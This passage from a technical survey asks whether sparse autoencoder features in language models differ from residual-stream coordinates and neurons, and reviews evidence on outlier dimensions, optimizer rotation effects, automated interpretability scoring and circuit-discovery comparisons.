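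When Cunningham and colleagues searched for an apostrophe feature, the top result was an "outlier dimension feature" that mainly reads an outlier coordinate. Because they tied the encoder and decoder directions together, the feature must also mainly write to that coordinate. They don't report its largest entry or how many such features the dictionary contains. But unless "mainly" is an exaggeration, it refutes the claim that no SAE feature aligns with a coordinate.

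The researchers who trained the 12-million-parameter model on children's stories mention early evidence that SAE features align with its outlier coordinates, but they give no figures and do not seem to have published a follow-up.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that features active on a large share of tokens tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, so the SAE uses two features to represent one line. An outlier coordinate that takes both positive and negative values could easily produce such a pair, and would then appear twice in a count of basis-aligned features.

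### When cosine and correlation disagree

A little algebra shows how the geometric test relates to the correlation test. Let $w$ be a feature's encoder vector, $p = w \cdot x$ the projection of the residual stream onto it, and $C$ the covariance matrix of the coordinates. Then

$$r(p, x_k) = \frac{\sum_j C_{kj}w_j}{\sqrt{C_{kk}}\,\sqrt{w^\top C\, w}}.$$

If all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, this correlation reduces to the cosine, $w_k/\lVert w\rVert$. If they are uncorrelated but differ in variance, the square of the correlation is the share $s_k$. The cosine and the correlation can disagree because of differences in scale, correlations between coordinates, or the feature's threshold.

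The table gives an idealized example of each combination, with Gaussian coordinates.

| Cosine | Correlation | Example | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The feature reads one coordinate and is active whenever it is above average | 1 and 0.86 |
| High | Low | The feature reads one coordinate but is active only when it is 3 standard deviations above average | 1 and 0.09 |
| Low | High | The feature has an entry of 0.1 on an outlier whose standard deviation is 100 times that of the others | 0.1 and 0.85 |
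| Low | Low | The feature points in a random direction among 1,000 coordinates that also carry 10,000 others | 0.11 and 0.03 |

A feature is a straightforward copy of a coordinate only if the cosine and the correlation are both high. If the cosine is high but the correlation is low, the feature may still contain no information beyond what is in the coordinate, as in the example, where it only applies a cut-off. It could also write to the coordinate while reading something quite different, as some of Shabalin and Piotrowski's features do with neurons.

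The feature with a cosine of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.85 has about the same cosine as the random direction, but its activation depends almost entirely on the outlier. Correlated coordinates can also produce a low cosine with a high correlation. If 100 coordinates rise and fall together, a feature that weights them equally has a cosine of 0.1 with each and is almost perfectly correlated with all of them. Calling this feature a copy of any one coordinate would be misleading, but a person could still read nearly the same signal from any one of them without an SAE.

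A low cosine and a low correlation together are good evidence that a feature is distributed. The evidence is stronger if the correlation is also low relative to its ceiling.

### The Spotlight Resonance Method

The measures so far treat each coordinate on its own. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, instead examines planes, each containing two of the axes under test. For coordinates $i$ and $j$, a "spotlight" direction turns through a full circle,

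$$b(\theta) = \cos\theta\; e_i + \sin\theta\; e_j,$$

and at each angle the method records the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine similarity with $b(\theta)$ is at least $\epsilon$. If the vectors cluster around the axes, the fraction peaks every 90 degrees. If they are indifferent to the axes, it stays flat. Bird repeats this for every pair of axes and usually sets $\epsilon$ to 0.9, so that the spotlight covers vectors within about 26 degrees.

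Bird tested this on small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The autoencoders used activation functions that acted along axes Bird chose to differ from the standard coordinates. After training, the vectors clustered around the activation function's axes, with no meaningful clustering around the standard ones. This supports the view that certain axes are special because of the nonlinearity, rather than because of how a computer stores the numbers.

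Bird did not test language models, and a spotlight of 26 degrees would be too narrow to find many outlier coordinates. The vector from the kurtosis example, with one entry of 20 among 1,279 ordinary ones, is about 61 degrees from the outlier's axis (a cosine of 0.49). The method may be more useful for an SAE's decoder vectors, where a peak at 0 degrees would indicate features aligned with one coordinate and a peak at 45 degrees would indicate features that divide their weight equally between two.

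### The SAE's own optimizer

Bird trained the autoencoders using gradient descent with momentum so that the optimizer would not introduce its own preferred axes. SAE researchers usually don't take this precaution. Cunningham and colleagues used Adam, and Korznikov and colleagues used AdamW, a close variant. Adam helps create outlier coordinates in language models, so it might also affect which directions an SAE learns.

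The SAE's loss does not change if we rotate all the activations and rotate every encoder and decoder vector to match, because each feature's activation and the reconstruction error stay the same. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimizer rotation equivariant if rotating the parameters rotates the whole course of training, and proves that stochastic gradient descent has this property. An SAE trained with stochastic gradient descent on rotated activations, from correspondingly rotated initial weights, would therefore be a rotated copy of the original SAE, which is generally not true with Adam.

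Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which did not change the output. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56% relative to their size. Under gradient descent, or a version of Adam with one shared step size, the copies remained practically identical. Reducing the learning rate may not make Adam behave like gradient descent. In a matrix-fitting task on real images, Adam's solution stayed hundreds to thousands of times further from gradient descent's than two gradient-descent runs were from each other.

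Adam might not make SAE features more aligned with the basis, because its first step changes every weight by about the same amount, which pushes a vector toward having equal entries. But the same is true when Adam trains a language model, and outlier coordinates appear anyway.

The SAE's random starting point could bias the test in the opposite direction. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder vectors often remain close to their initial values. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in which every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. One of these explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unrestricted SAE. A random start is nearly at right angles to every coordinate, so no feature in the restricted SAE could have a cosine much above 0.7 with any of them. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when none of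 its decoder vectors can align with a coordinate. If training barely moved a decoder vector, the fact that it spans many coordinates is weak evidence that the model's own feature does.

### Rotating the activations and retraining

A controlled experiment could separate the model's preferences from the optimizer's:

1. Record the activations and train an SAE on them.
2. Apply a random rotation to the same activations and train another SAE with the same settings.
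3. Rotate the new SAE's features back into the model's coordinates.
4. Compare the largest entries, weight shares and participation ratios of the two dictionaries.

If the dictionary from the rotated data is just as concentrated on the model's coordinates, the concentration comes from the activations. If its features instead line up with the arbitrary axes in which the SAE was trained, the concentration comes from Adam. Singh notes that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam, so reordering them and flipping some of their signs would be a useful check on the procedure. A researcher could also skip the rotation and train the SAE with Muon or the shared-step version of Adam, neither of which has preferred axes.

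Comparing the two dictionaries feature by feature would exaggerate the effect of rotation, because features also change with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when just the seed differed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that change between seeds tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions. The data determine such a region but not which directions within it become features, so an optimizer's preference for certain axes could matter most there. The experiment therefore needs several seeds with and without rotation, and should compare whole distributions rather than individual features.

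No published study seems to have rotated a language model's activations and retrained an SAE on them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* instead removed the subspace of the frequently active features before retraining. Hardly any such features then appeared, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that the frequent features come from the model and not from SAE training. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) rotated the inputs to an image network's early nonlinearities and retrained the later layers, which could not recover the lost accuracy. Since rotating the inputs to a nonlinearity changes what the network computes, this result again concerns neurons rather than residual-stream coordinates.

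The closest study of residual streams is *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), by the independent researcher McCann. McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and fitted the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto another's. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another's activations very badly, and in most layers it did worse than always predicting the average. Once McCann applied the fitted rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. McCann rotated the activations but did not retrain the SAE on them, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of Adam.

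McCann's fitted rotation is evidence against the claim that every feature is a coordinate. If each model put its features on coordinates, but in a different order, the rotation would mostly reorder the coordinates. McCann found that it was no closer to a reordering than a random rotation would be. However, this test weights all 512 coordinates equally, so it could easily miss a few outlier coordinates with features of their own.

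McCann also found that when each model had its own SAE, the decoder vectors of different SAEs matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers, without any rotation. This is hard to explain if the models' features differ by a random rotation, because the best match among 4,096 decoder vectors should then have a cosine of only about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. In that case, neither the match nor the number of coordinates the vectors span would be much evidence about the models.

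## Comparing what features and coordinates respond to

Even if no feature matched any coordinate, the coordinates could be just as easy to interpret, and training an SAE would then be hard to justify. To compare the two, researchers collect text on which a feature or coordinate is active, describe what the text has in common, and test how well the description predicts its activation on other text.

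### Scoring a description

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated version of this test in 2023, with GPT-4 describing every neuron in GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to features and coordinates in four steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web pages. Record the unit's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
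2. Select the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask what the unit responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten new fragments, five highly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations. The correlation is the unit's score.

In one dictionary for layer 1, the first five features scored between −0.11 and 0.57. GPT-4's description of one feature as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while its description of another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

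A low score can mean that the unit has no simple meaning, or just that GPT-4 described it badly. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) criticize description-based scores for not distinguishing the two. In a 2025 version of the paper, they propose a test that needs no description, in which an evaluator tries to pick out the one passage that does not activate a feature from several that do. To use this test on coordinates, a researcher would first have to choose a threshold for activation, because a coordinate has some value on every token.

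The mix of fragments in step 3 can also produce misleadingly high scores. Suppose a coordinate averages 7 in each of the five highly activating fragments and 2 in each of the five random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 across tokens within a fragment. A description like "text full of numbers" might be enough to predict 7 for the first group and 2 for the second. The score would be about 0.93, even though the description predicts none of the variation within a fragment. On the random fragments alone, the score would be about 0.

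A description with a good score may still be wrong about much of what a unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

### Features and coordinates in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features from the residual stream of Pythia-70M with 150 units of each of four other kinds:

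- coordinates;
- random directions;
- principal components (PCA), which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them;
- independent components (ICA), which are directions along which the activations are as far from Gaussian as possible.

The features scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the ICA directions, and in layer 5, the last layer, they scored hardly better than the alternatives.

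Features in later layers may score low because they are more complex, or because they are easier to describe by what they make the model predict. The scoring method uses only the text that activates a unit, so it could miss this effect on predictions. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in the last layer that is active inside parentheses and makes the model predict the closing one. Even if this explains the low scores, the evidence that features are more interpretable than coordinates comes mostly from the first few layers of a small model.

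Two checks support the early-layer result. When Cunningham and colleagues scored units using only random fragments, all the scores fell, but the features still scored highest. The advantage also appeared in dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has coordinates, so it doesn't depend on splitting the activations into more, narrower units.

### Coordinates and random directions

In the same experiment, Cunningham and colleagues found that the coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions. They should have been easier if training tended to put concepts on coordinates. The coordinates of Pythia-70M therefore seem, on the whole, no more meaningful than the axes one would get by rotating the model.

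This is consistent with the evidence for outlier coordinates, since a coordinate that mostly controls the scale of the others need not represent anything a person would recognize in the text.

However, the test could easily miss a small difference, such as an advantage of 0.05 for coordinates. The scores of those five layer-1 features have a standard deviation of about 0.28. If other units vary as much, the difference between two averages of 150 units has a standard error of about 0.03. The test is even less sensitive to a few unusual coordinates. If 10 of the 512 were outliers, a random sample of 150 would include about three, and raising all three scores by 0.5 would raise the average by only 0.01.

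The result also applies only to models trained in the ordinary way. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models in which some layers keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero. Single units in these models often represent recognizable concepts. For example, one unit represents "work" and corresponds to the same residual-stream coordinate in every layer.

Researchers had already disagreed about whether single units in image models were more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units. Both sets seemed equally coherent, so they doubted that single units were special. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Network Dissection*. They counted how many human-labeled concepts,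 such as objects and textures, matched individual units, and found fewer matches after rotating the representation, although rotation removes no information.

The two studies used different standards, and a set of images can look coherent without matching a labeled concept. Bau and colleagues' result is also less surprising than it would be for the residual stream, because image networks apply nonlinear functions to individual units. Cunningham and colleagues' result is closer to that of Szegedy and colleagues, but the rotation argument gives a reason to expect it for the vectors they studied.

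### The apostrophe histograms

Averages don't show what makes a coordinate hard to describe, so Cunningham and colleagues plotted which tokens activate an apostrophe feature, number 556 in its dictionary, at each level of activation. Most of these tokens were apostrophes, especially at high activations. The tokens at low activations were related to apostrophes, such as other punctuation.

They made the same plot for coordinate 21, which they chose for its extreme value on an apostrophe, not for its closeness to the feature. Apostrophes made up a large fraction of the tokens at the top of the coordinate's range but very few in the middle and lower parts. Someone who saw only the top examples might call it an apostrophe coordinate, even though most of its activity is on other tokens.

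Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had warned about this kind of mistake in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated a unit in BERT often seemed to share a single concept, but the top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. The researchers attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrow range of text in any one dataset.

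*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to take a direction as input and write text that strongly activates it, which avoids searching a fixed collection of text. In a 27-billion-parameter model, batches of eight such texts activated 89% of the SAE features tested. But descriptions based on these texts were worse than those based on ordinary text, so the method is better suited to checking a description than to replacing the usual examples. It accepts any direction, so one could also use it on coordinates.

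The histograms are a good illustration but not a representative comparison, because the method works only for features that respond to a small set of tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues set out to find an apostrophe feature. Feature 556 also does not detect all apostrophes, since other features in the dictionary respond to those in words like "I'll" and "don't".

The plots also exaggerate the difference between the feature and coordinate 21 because they include every value of the coordinate, with no threshold. If the coordinate counted as active only at the top of its range, its histogram would look much more like the feature's, though it would still be less specific.

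The sign of a response also matters. Coordinate 21 was strongly negative on the apostrophe in the search sentence. When scoring coordinates and random directions, Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative values with zero, which would have erased this response. This treats coordinates and random directions equally, but the positive and negative sides of each coordinate need separate scores, as with correlations.

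### Giving other units a threshold

Features are active only above a threshold, which removes weak, noisy activations and could make features easier to describe. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues allowed only $K$ of the PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, where $K$ was the average number of active features in a comparable SAE. Thresholding accounted for no more than a small fraction of the features' advantage. They report this control only for PCA and ICA, so it makes thresholding a less likely explanation for the low scores of coordinates but does not rule it out.

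Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) provide some of the missing evidence in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They used a score called fuzzing, which takes less compute. A language model is given a unit's description and text with certain tokens marked, and it judges whether the right tokens are marked. Guessing gives about 0.5. Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than the other automated scores they compared, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The table gives median scores for Gemma 2 9B.

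| Units | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Any unit, with a random description | 0.51 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.55 |
| Neurons, keeping the 256 most active per token | 0.59 |
| Neurons, keeping the 32 most active per token | 0.62 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 |
| SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 |

Making the neurons sparser helped slightly, but they still scored far below the features. The gap was larger in Llama 3.1 8B, where keeping the top 32 neurons gave 0.55 and SAE features in the residual stream scored 0.81. It is unclear whether "neurons" here means hidden units or coordinates, so the result does not settle the question for coordinates.

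The untrained SAE is more directly relevant because it is effectively the missing control for random directions. It has 131,072 random directions, and only the 50 with the highest values are active on each token. It scores only slightly better than a random description. If coordinates are about as interpretable as random directions, as they seem to be in Pythia-70M, we should expect a threshold not to help them much either. This inference combines two models and two scoring methods, so it is weaker than a direct test of coordinates with thresholds.

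### Anthropic's ratings

Templeton and colleagues scored 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet for interpretability. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activation on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The researchers also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

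In a further test, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text that activated a unit matched the unit's description. Features again scored higher than neurons from the previous layer. The test measures specificity (whether the concept is present when the unit is active), so a feature that responds to only a few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could still be perfectly specific. It does not measure sensitivity (whether the unit is active when the concept is present), which Templeton and colleagues found harder to assess.

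The ratings did not cover coordinates. Features probably have an even larger advantage over coordinates than over neurons, because coordinates lack the nonlinearity that neurons have, but this is a guess based on the architecture.

### Interpretable features in random models

A high score shows that a unit responds to something describable, but not that the model learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

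The control suggests that the scores come from information about the input token, which a random transformer still passes on and an SAE can recover. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

An apostrophe feature is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, because a random model might also have features for single tokens. It is still a good counterexample to the claim that features are coordinates. This objection applies less to Cunningham and colleagues' scores than it would to scores for large models, because Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random models for small models such as Pythia-70M.

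### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. Besides the SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values, they trained two stricter versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, so the SAE could learn what each feature responds to but not the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The other had fixed random encoder directions, so the SAE could learn only the thresholds and the decoder.

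The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text. The table gives results for one type of SAE with about 160 active features per token. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, where 0.5 is chance level. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

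| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini was given 200 random features from each SAE to describe, then used each description to classify 50 sequences that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values.

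Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong a summary of the table, because their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric. The baseline that matches full training on causal editing does worse on sparse probing, and the one that comes closest on sparse probing does much worse on causal editing. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

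A high interpretability score does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own directions. Features kept near their random starting directions can also score well, and they cannot align with coordinates. An SAE can therefore pass tests of whether its features are interpretable and distinct from coordinates without having learned its decoder directions from the model in any detail.

The metrics may be part of the problem. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, and concludes that researchers should stop using two of its metrics and that the others are noisy. A test that barely separates good SAEs from bad ones will also have trouble separating trained SAEs from partly random ones. Some newer scores seem to do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports two that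 are clearly lower for an untrained SAE on the image model CLIP, although another is higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

None of this makes coordinates more interpretable. Only about 30% of the random-encoder SAE's features scored above 0.7, which suggests that learning what to respond to matters a great deal. Still, 30% is not negligible for random directions with learned thresholds, and it is more than one would expect from the untrained SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested, where three-quarters of the features scored 0.60 or less. The learned thresholds, the different models or the different scoring methods could explain the gap. Some coordinates might also become interpretable if they had their own thresholds.

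A researcher could test this by changing Korznikov and colleagues' design slightly, fixing the SAE's encoder directions to the coordinate axes instead of random directions and letting it learn the thresholds. Each axis would get one feature for its positive direction and one for its negative direction, or 4,608 features in total for Gemma 2 2B. Comparing these with 4,608 random encoder directions would show whether the coordinate axes differ from random directions, and comparing them with a fully trained SAE of the same size would show how much interpretability comes from learning the directions. Nobody seems to have published these comparisons.

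## Comparing what features and coordinates do inside the model

A unit can respond to something recognizable without affecting the model's output. To find out what units do, researchers change their values and measure how the output changes. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a behavior and a number $m$ that measures it, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The teachers".
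2. Estimate how much each unit affects $m$.
3. Keep the $k$ units with the largest effects, and set every other unit to its average value over a dataset.
4. See how much of the behavior survives.

The units that remain are called a circuit, and setting the others to their averages is called mean ablation. The number of units required in a circuit depends on how widely the model spreads the information it uses. Suppose a signal lies along a direction with equal weight on all 4,096 coordinates. Keeping $k$ coordinates preserves $k/4{,}096$ of the signal, so preserving half takes 2,048. If the direction is random, some entries are larger, and keeping the largest 500 or so would preserve half. If the signal lies on a single coordinate, that coordinate is enough. In all three cases, a single SAE feature is enough if it matches the signal's direction.

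### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, $M\setminus C$ everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated. Two scores describe the circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores the correct verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores it 0.5 points above. If keeping only the circuit gives a gap of 3.3, the faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. If ablating only the circuit leaves a gap of 1.2, the completeness is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$. Ideal faithfulness is 1 and ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

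A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. For example, if two units carry the same signal and a later layer uses whichever is larger, a circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that circuit changes nothing, because the later layer then uses the other unit, so its completeness, where lower is better, is also 1.

### Estimating each unit's effect

The most direct way to measure a unit's effect is to run the model on "The teacher", replace the unit's value with its value on "The teachers", and record the change in $m$. Doing this separately for hundreds of thousands of units is too slow, so researchers usually estimate the effect from the gradient:

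$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{new}}-a_{\text{old}}).$$

This method, called attribution patching, estimates every unit's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. It can be inaccurate when $m$ depends on the unit nonlinearly. If $m=a^2$ and $a$ rises from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, but the gradient at 1 gives an estimate of 4. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 1 to 3, which gives 8. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most units but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps.

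### Features against basis-aligned units

Marks and colleagues tested whether models choose the right verb form in four kinds of sentence, including ones with another noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They compared SAE features with basis-aligned units, which are single entries of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 features explained most of the behavior, while it took about 1,500 basis-aligned units to explain half of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the numbers were 500 and 50,000. These scores cover only the last two-thirds of each circuit because the early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones used to find the circuits.

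The feature circuits also included error nodes. An SAE only approximately reconstructs its input, so Marks and colleagues added what it missed back into the model and treated this leftover vector as one node. In Pythia-70M, each error node contains 512 numbers, so a hypothetical circuit with 90 features and 10 error nodes would count as 100 nodes but preserve 5,210 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be compared fairly with single units, and they also tested circuits without them. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness it could reach. The faithfulness results therefore don't show that a few residual-stream features are enough on their own.

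The completeness results are more convincing, because leaving the error nodes in place makes the test harder for features. Any information the errors contain about the subject would help the model keep choosing the right verb. Even so, ablating a few features eliminated the behavior, whereas eliminating it with basis-aligned units required ablating hundreds in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B.

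### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether changing features has a more specific effect than changing basis-aligned units. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers relied heavily on gender. They then ablated the units that most affected how well each classifier predicted gender, 55 in Pythia-70M and 43 in Gemma 2 2B. The table gives accuracies in percent on a balanced set of biographies. A gender accuracy of 50 means that the classifier's answers match gender no more often than chance.

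| Model | Ablated units | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia-70M | Basis-aligned units | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Features | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Basis-aligned units | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Features | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

Ablating features nearly removed the dependence on gender in both models. Ablating basis-aligned units helped somewhat in Pythia-70M and made the Gemma classifier worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the units most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession, which is expected if both kinds of information are spread over the same coordinates.

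Comparing equal numbers of features and coordinates favors the features, because 55 coordinates can carry only a small part of a signal spread across many coordinates. But ablating more coordinates would probably also remove more information about profession.

In another version of the experiment, Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove by looking at the text that most activated each feature and at the feature's direct effects on the model's predictions. This worked even better for Pythia-70M, raising the worst group's accuracy to 76.0%. They gave up on doing the same with basis-aligned units because hardly any were interpretable.

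### A stronger basis to compare with

Arora and colleagues objected that basis-aligned units are a weak baseline, because MLP hidden units have a nonlinearity and should be easier to separate. They repeated the verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, ranking units on 300 sentence pairs and evaluating circuits on another 40. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, even though the MLP's second matrix computes those outputs directly from the hidden units.

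With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP, a different attribution method, eliminated this difference, and about 200 hidden units then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The hidden units matched the SAE features even though only the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

RelP computes a gradient as if the model's nonlinear steps were linear. For example, it holds RMSNorm's divisor fixed, along with the weights that each attention head puts on earlier tokens. This approximation affects only the ranking, because the researchers evaluate the circuits on the original model.

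Llama's hidden units need one more correction, because each is a product of two numbers computed from the residual stream. If the numbers are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 twice, which totals 12, but the product is 6. RelP halves the gradient at these multiplications so that the scores add up to the product. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

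RelP also made circuits of residual-stream and MLP output coordinates more faithful. It slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs but not those built from SAEs on the residual stream. Some of the coordinates' apparent disadvantage therefore came from the method used to choose them. Still, circuits built from hidden units were smaller than those built from any of the model's other vectors, including the residual stream.

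Several further checks support the comparison between hidden units and coordinates:

- Hidden units also gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues set ablated units to zero instead of their averages, in a version of the test that ranked units without using paired sentences.
- In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of hidden units were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Results for Gemma 2 9B followed the same pattern.
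- Increasing the size of the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from about 16,000 features to 65,000 made little difference to the size of their circuits, so features don't seem to win just because there are more of them to choose from.

The distribution of attribution scores helps explain the gap. Scores for hidden units varied more and had more extreme values, so a circuit could reach the same total effect with fewer units. The highest-scoring hidden units were also spread fairly evenly through the model, while the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers. The highest-scoring residual-stream coordinates also tended to be in later layers.

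Single hidden units can have recognizable effects. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing a given city, changing one hidden unit in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their examples.

Whether features outperform basis directions therefore depends on which basis they are compared with. On verb agreement, the circuits needed were far smaller with SAE features than with MLP output coordinates, but no smaller than with hidden units chosen with RelP.

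The quality of the attribution method also matters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score. When Arora and colleagues tested RelP on it with Llama 3.1 8B, RelP averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random circuits. A simpler gradient method also reached 0.08. The benchmark builds circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so these results support RelP as a ranking method but don't compare features with coordinates.

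### Swapping one piece of information

Another part of the benchmark compares SAE features directly with residual-stream coordinates. Mueller and colleagues tested whether they could change one piece of information in a model without disturbing others. For example, they might run the model on a prompt about Paris but copy some of the residual stream's coordinates from a prompt about Tokyo. If those coordinates represent the city's continent, the model should place Paris in Asia, but its answers about the city's country and language should stay the same.

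The researchers trained a mask to select the coordinates to copy, and did the same for SAE features. They also used distributed alignment search, which trains new directions for each piece of information. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the expected answer in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last two rows use multiple-choice science questions.

| Information | Trained directions | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
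|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| City's country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| City's language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the correct answer | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| The answer itself | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |

SAE features did worse than coordinates on all five pieces of information. This is good evidence that features can differ from coordinates without being more useful.

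The score doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask selects, so a mask that copies a thousand can score as well as one that copies three. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model puts each piece of information on one coordinate. It also means that spreading a signal over many coordinates is much less of a handicap here than in Marks and colleagues' test, which counts units. The trained directions still score higher than the coordinates in every row, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions not aligned with the basis are generally better units of analysis.

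A useful control would rotate the coordinates randomly and train the masks again. If the rotated coordinates did equally well, the good results would come from training the mask and not from anything special about the original coordinates. The closest comparison in the benchmark uses principal components, which are also perpendicular to each other. For Llama, these did better than coordinates at representing the position of the correct science answer (72% against 69%) but worse at representing the city's continent (62% against 68%).

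The poor results may also be due more to the particular SAEs than to unsupervised methods in general. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a newer unsupervised method, based on the local geometry of the activations, that consistently beat the benchmark's unsupervised baselines and isolated a city's continent better than the trained directions did.

### Models with readable coordinates

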